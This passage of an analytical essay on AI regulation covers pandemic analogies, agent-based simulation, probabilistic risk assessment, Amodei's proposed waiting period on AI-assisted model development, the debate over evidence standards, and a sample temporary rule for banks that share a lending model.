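| The same every week | £10 million | 50% |
| Double every week | £1,023 million | 0.5% |

If losses double, the regulator could pause the system for about 200 false alarms for every real fault it catches, and the pauses would still do more good than harm. If losses stay level, it should wait until a fault is more likely than not. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the harm spreads, which is why Kolt and colleagues tell regulators to look first at how closely an AI system is connected to others.

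### Where the pandemic analogy fails

Regulators have no measure for AI comparable to the case counts that let epidemiologists see an outbreak doubling. The number of users or the time horizons of AI systems can double without harm doubling. Officials in a pandemic also know roughly what to reduce, which is contact between people, whereas officials regulating AI may not know which connection between AI systems is dangerous. Unlike a virus, AI is also something millions of people want.

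Early action can also cause harm, and that harm can compound. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became a pandemic, and stopped after the vaccine was linked to a rare paralysing illness. In the flash crash, firms paused trading as a precaution, which made prices fall further. A regulator that pauses a widely used AI system could similarly cause cascading failures if hospitals or banks have no substitute.

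The analogy supports having the power to act early more than using it often. Regulators can prepare with little effort before they know whether they will need to pause anything, for example by finding out which organisations rely on which systems.

### Testing a rule in simulation

Regulators could look for such side effects in a simulation before they adopt a rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends using *agent-based models* for AI policy, in which many simulated people or firms each follow their own rules of behaviour and react to one another. It recommends them mainly for exploring how companies might adapt to a rule and where the rule might backfire, and puts little weight on their predictions.

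The record of CovidSim, the best-known agent-based model in recent policy, supports that caution. Researchers at Imperial College London used it in March 2020 to compare measures such as household quarantine and school closures before the British government imposed them. It simulated individuals catching and passing on the virus at home, school, work and elsewhere. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no measures and no change in behaviour, but nobody can check that figure against actual deaths because the country locked down.

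For a 2020 article in the *BMJ*, Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reran the Imperial model. They found that it would have forecast the course of the epidemic well with each infected person initially passing the virus to about 3.5 others. The Imperial team had mainly assumed 2.4, but Rice and colleagues had the advantage of choosing their number after the outbreak. Wouter Edeling and colleagues were more critical in 2021. They found that 19 of the model's 940 inputs drove most of the variation in its results, that it could magnify uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300%, and that it fitted later data poorly. An official in March 2020 could have trusted the model to show which measures would slow the virus, but not to predict how many people would die.

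Researchers modelling AI agents in banking would have less data than Imperial's researchers, who had decades of it on households, schools and earlier epidemics. There is no comparable record of how banks behave when they share a language model. A regulator could still simulate a rule under hundreds of different assumptions about the banks. If the rule prevented a credit crunch under most of them and did little damage under the rest, the regulator would have a reason to try it. If it worked only when every bank reacted slowly, the regulator would know to study how quickly banks react.

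### Risk assessment without a record of failures

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. They trace each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core and combine the probabilities of the steps. If a pump fails in one year out of 100, and its backup fails one time in 100 when it is needed, both will fail about once in 10,000 years, if the failures are independent.

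*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers cannot break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody anticipated. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

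In their version, assessors begin with the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each might lead to harm in society, and work backwards from possible harms to their possible causes. For each path they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

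Wide probability ranges reflect real uncertainty, but multiplying them produces an even wider range. If a path to disaster has three steps, and assessors put the chance of each at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of all three lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A government might ignore a one-in-a-million risk but ban a product over a one-in-a-thousand risk. The written assumptions are probably more valuable than the totals, because a critic can dispute a particular step instead of the whole warning. The method also traces harm through society, which model tests alone do not, but it can miss systems-level risks because it starts from one AI system.

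### Amodei's waiting period

The most concrete recent proposal is a speed limit on the feedback loop in which AI companies use their models to help build better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this limit one of its five principles for legislation. In the extreme form of the loop, *recursive self-improvement*, each model builds its successor without human involvement.

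Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and that wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

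If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company doing its research with a 60-day-old model is using one whose horizon is about a third shorter than the newest model's. At 14 days, the difference is under a tenth. These figures are rough because models improve in jumps, but they suggest that the delay would be modest because the company could continue its research with a model that is nearly as good.

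Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated the effect by simulating AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the simulation's median results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
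|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but on these figures the proposed wait would gain about four months. The two analyses share a model, so they do not independently confirm each other, and the model has no record of successful predictions about events of this kind. It is more useful for comparing measures. For example, Lifland found that postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, much less than repeated 14-day waits would.

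Critics of the proposal mostly want it to go further. Lifland supports a waiting period but would rather limit the computing power companies devote to AI research, and thinks a safe slowdown would require many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked after the September essay whether the industry should regulate itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

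The waiting period fits two of Kolt and colleagues' principles well because regulators would not have to prove harm first and the agency could adjust the period's length as it learned more. However, the safety benefit depends on what evaluators do with the time.

### How much evidence is enough

Kolt and colleagues complain that regulators often avoid hard decisions by waiting for more evidence. Other researchers worry more about laws passed on too little evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics argued that policy should follow from a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which was still immature. A law based on speculation could burden universities and small developers and still miss the real danger.

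Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is valuable but argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study. Companies also choose what to disclose about their own systems. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for decades.

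The charge of bias towards measurable harms is convincing. An academic can test a hiring tool for discrimination with a few hundred invented applications. Showing that a shared model could trigger a credit crunch would require confidential data from dozens of banks, or evidence from a crunch that had already happened. A government that demands the same proof for both risks will regulate the first and not the second, even if it considers them equally serious. The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice included a similar test of whether earlier work had shown that developers could assess a risk.

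The tobacco comparison is weaker because by the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was disputing it. For many of AI's systems-level risks, such evidence does not yet exist, so people who ask for it are not necessarily stalling. A low standard of proof can also help a company that wants rules its rivals cannot afford to follow.

The two sides are closer on what governments should do now. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and document models. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency, and argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. A sensible compromise is to set the standard of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. A plausible concern is enough to justify making banks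 report which models they use, since the government can drop the requirement if it proves useless, but banning a model should require much stronger evidence.

### Objections to acting early

A calculation may show that two hundred false alarms are acceptable, but it leaves out their effect on compliance. Each one makes companies and the public less likely to obey the next, and they would stop listening long before the two-hundredth. A regulator can protect its credibility by making its early responses mild, such as a request for data or a human check, and reserving shutdowns for cases with stronger evidence.

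Vague powers are harder to avoid. If officials can block "unacceptable" risks, a hostile official could use that power against a company that had annoyed the government, and a friendly official could decline to use it. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet settle such cases, but supports the power anyway because he trusts companies' judgement less. Courts can provide another check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights Amodei's view that companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation.

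Complexity researchers sometimes add to the vagueness of proposals for regulating AI. In *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025) want regulation to promote resilience, a system's ability to absorb shocks and reorganise without losing its essential functions. They value the word partly because different disciplines can interpret it differently. That flexibility helps ecologists and economists talk to each other, but a legal requirement has to be specific enough for a company to know whether it has broken the law.

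Some claims about complex systems also cannot be disproved. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that regulation tends to move harm elsewhere, so an apparent improvement in one field may hide a deterioration in another. This certainly happens, but if every success is treated as evidence that harm has moved out of sight, no result could show that a rule works. Warnings of catastrophe have a similar weakness, because the people who issue them can attribute the outcome to luck or precautions whenever nothing happens. Both kinds of claim can be tested if their supporters say in advance where the harm should appear, by when and how large it should be.

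Opponents of regulation can also appeal to complexity. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1974 Nobel lecture that officials know too little about complex economies to steer them, and a company could say the same about AI. The argument has some merit, since a badly designed pause could make a crash worse. But the same uncertainty applies to the effects of leaving AI alone. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, which favours temporary rules over both permanent bans and waiting.

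### A temporary rule for shared lending models

The 40 banks that share one small model, and provide 60% of a country's business lending, offer a case for such a rule. In Britain, it might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Standing duty | Banks tell their supervisor, the PRA, which models they use in lending, including adapted copies of downloaded ones |
| Trigger | Banks with at least 25% of business lending share a model, and their cuts to credit lines reach three times the usual weekly number |
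| Responder | The PRA, which orders all of these banks to act on the same day |
| Response | A loan officer checks each cut before it takes effect |
| Expiry | The order ends after ten working days, with one extension if the PRA publishes its reasons; the whole rule lapses after three years unless the PRA renews it |

Suppose the 40 banks normally cut a total of 1,000 credit lines a week. When the model's error about the jump in energy costs pushes the number past 3,000, the PRA issues its order. The bakery keeps its credit while someone reads its accounts. If each check takes two hours, 3,000 checks take 6,000 hours, or 150 hours per bank, about a week's work for four full-time staff.

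The trigger depends on how many lenders share the model and how they are behaving, so it would work even though the model is far below the AI Act's training threshold. The PRA would not need to know why the model had failed, or even whether it had. The response imposes a small enough burden that several false alarms would be tolerable. Because every bank receives the order at the same time, none loses business by being the only one to wait.

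The PRA could also make the rule testable by announcing, before adopting it, that it will raise the trigger if loan officers overturn fewer than one cut in 20 during the first three orders. So few reversals would suggest that the model was mostly right. But loan officers who simply approve the model's recommendations would produce the same result, so the PRA would have to recheck a sample of their decisions.

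The rule could still do damage. In a real recession, some failing companies would borrow more during the ten days and never repay it. Banks might also rush to cut credit as the total approached 3,000, as traders sometimes rush to sell when they expect an exchange to halt trading. A simulation could show how fast banks would have to cut credit to cancel the rule's benefit. The PRA could then decide whether to keep the exact trigger secret, though this would reduce the clarity that makes the rule fair.
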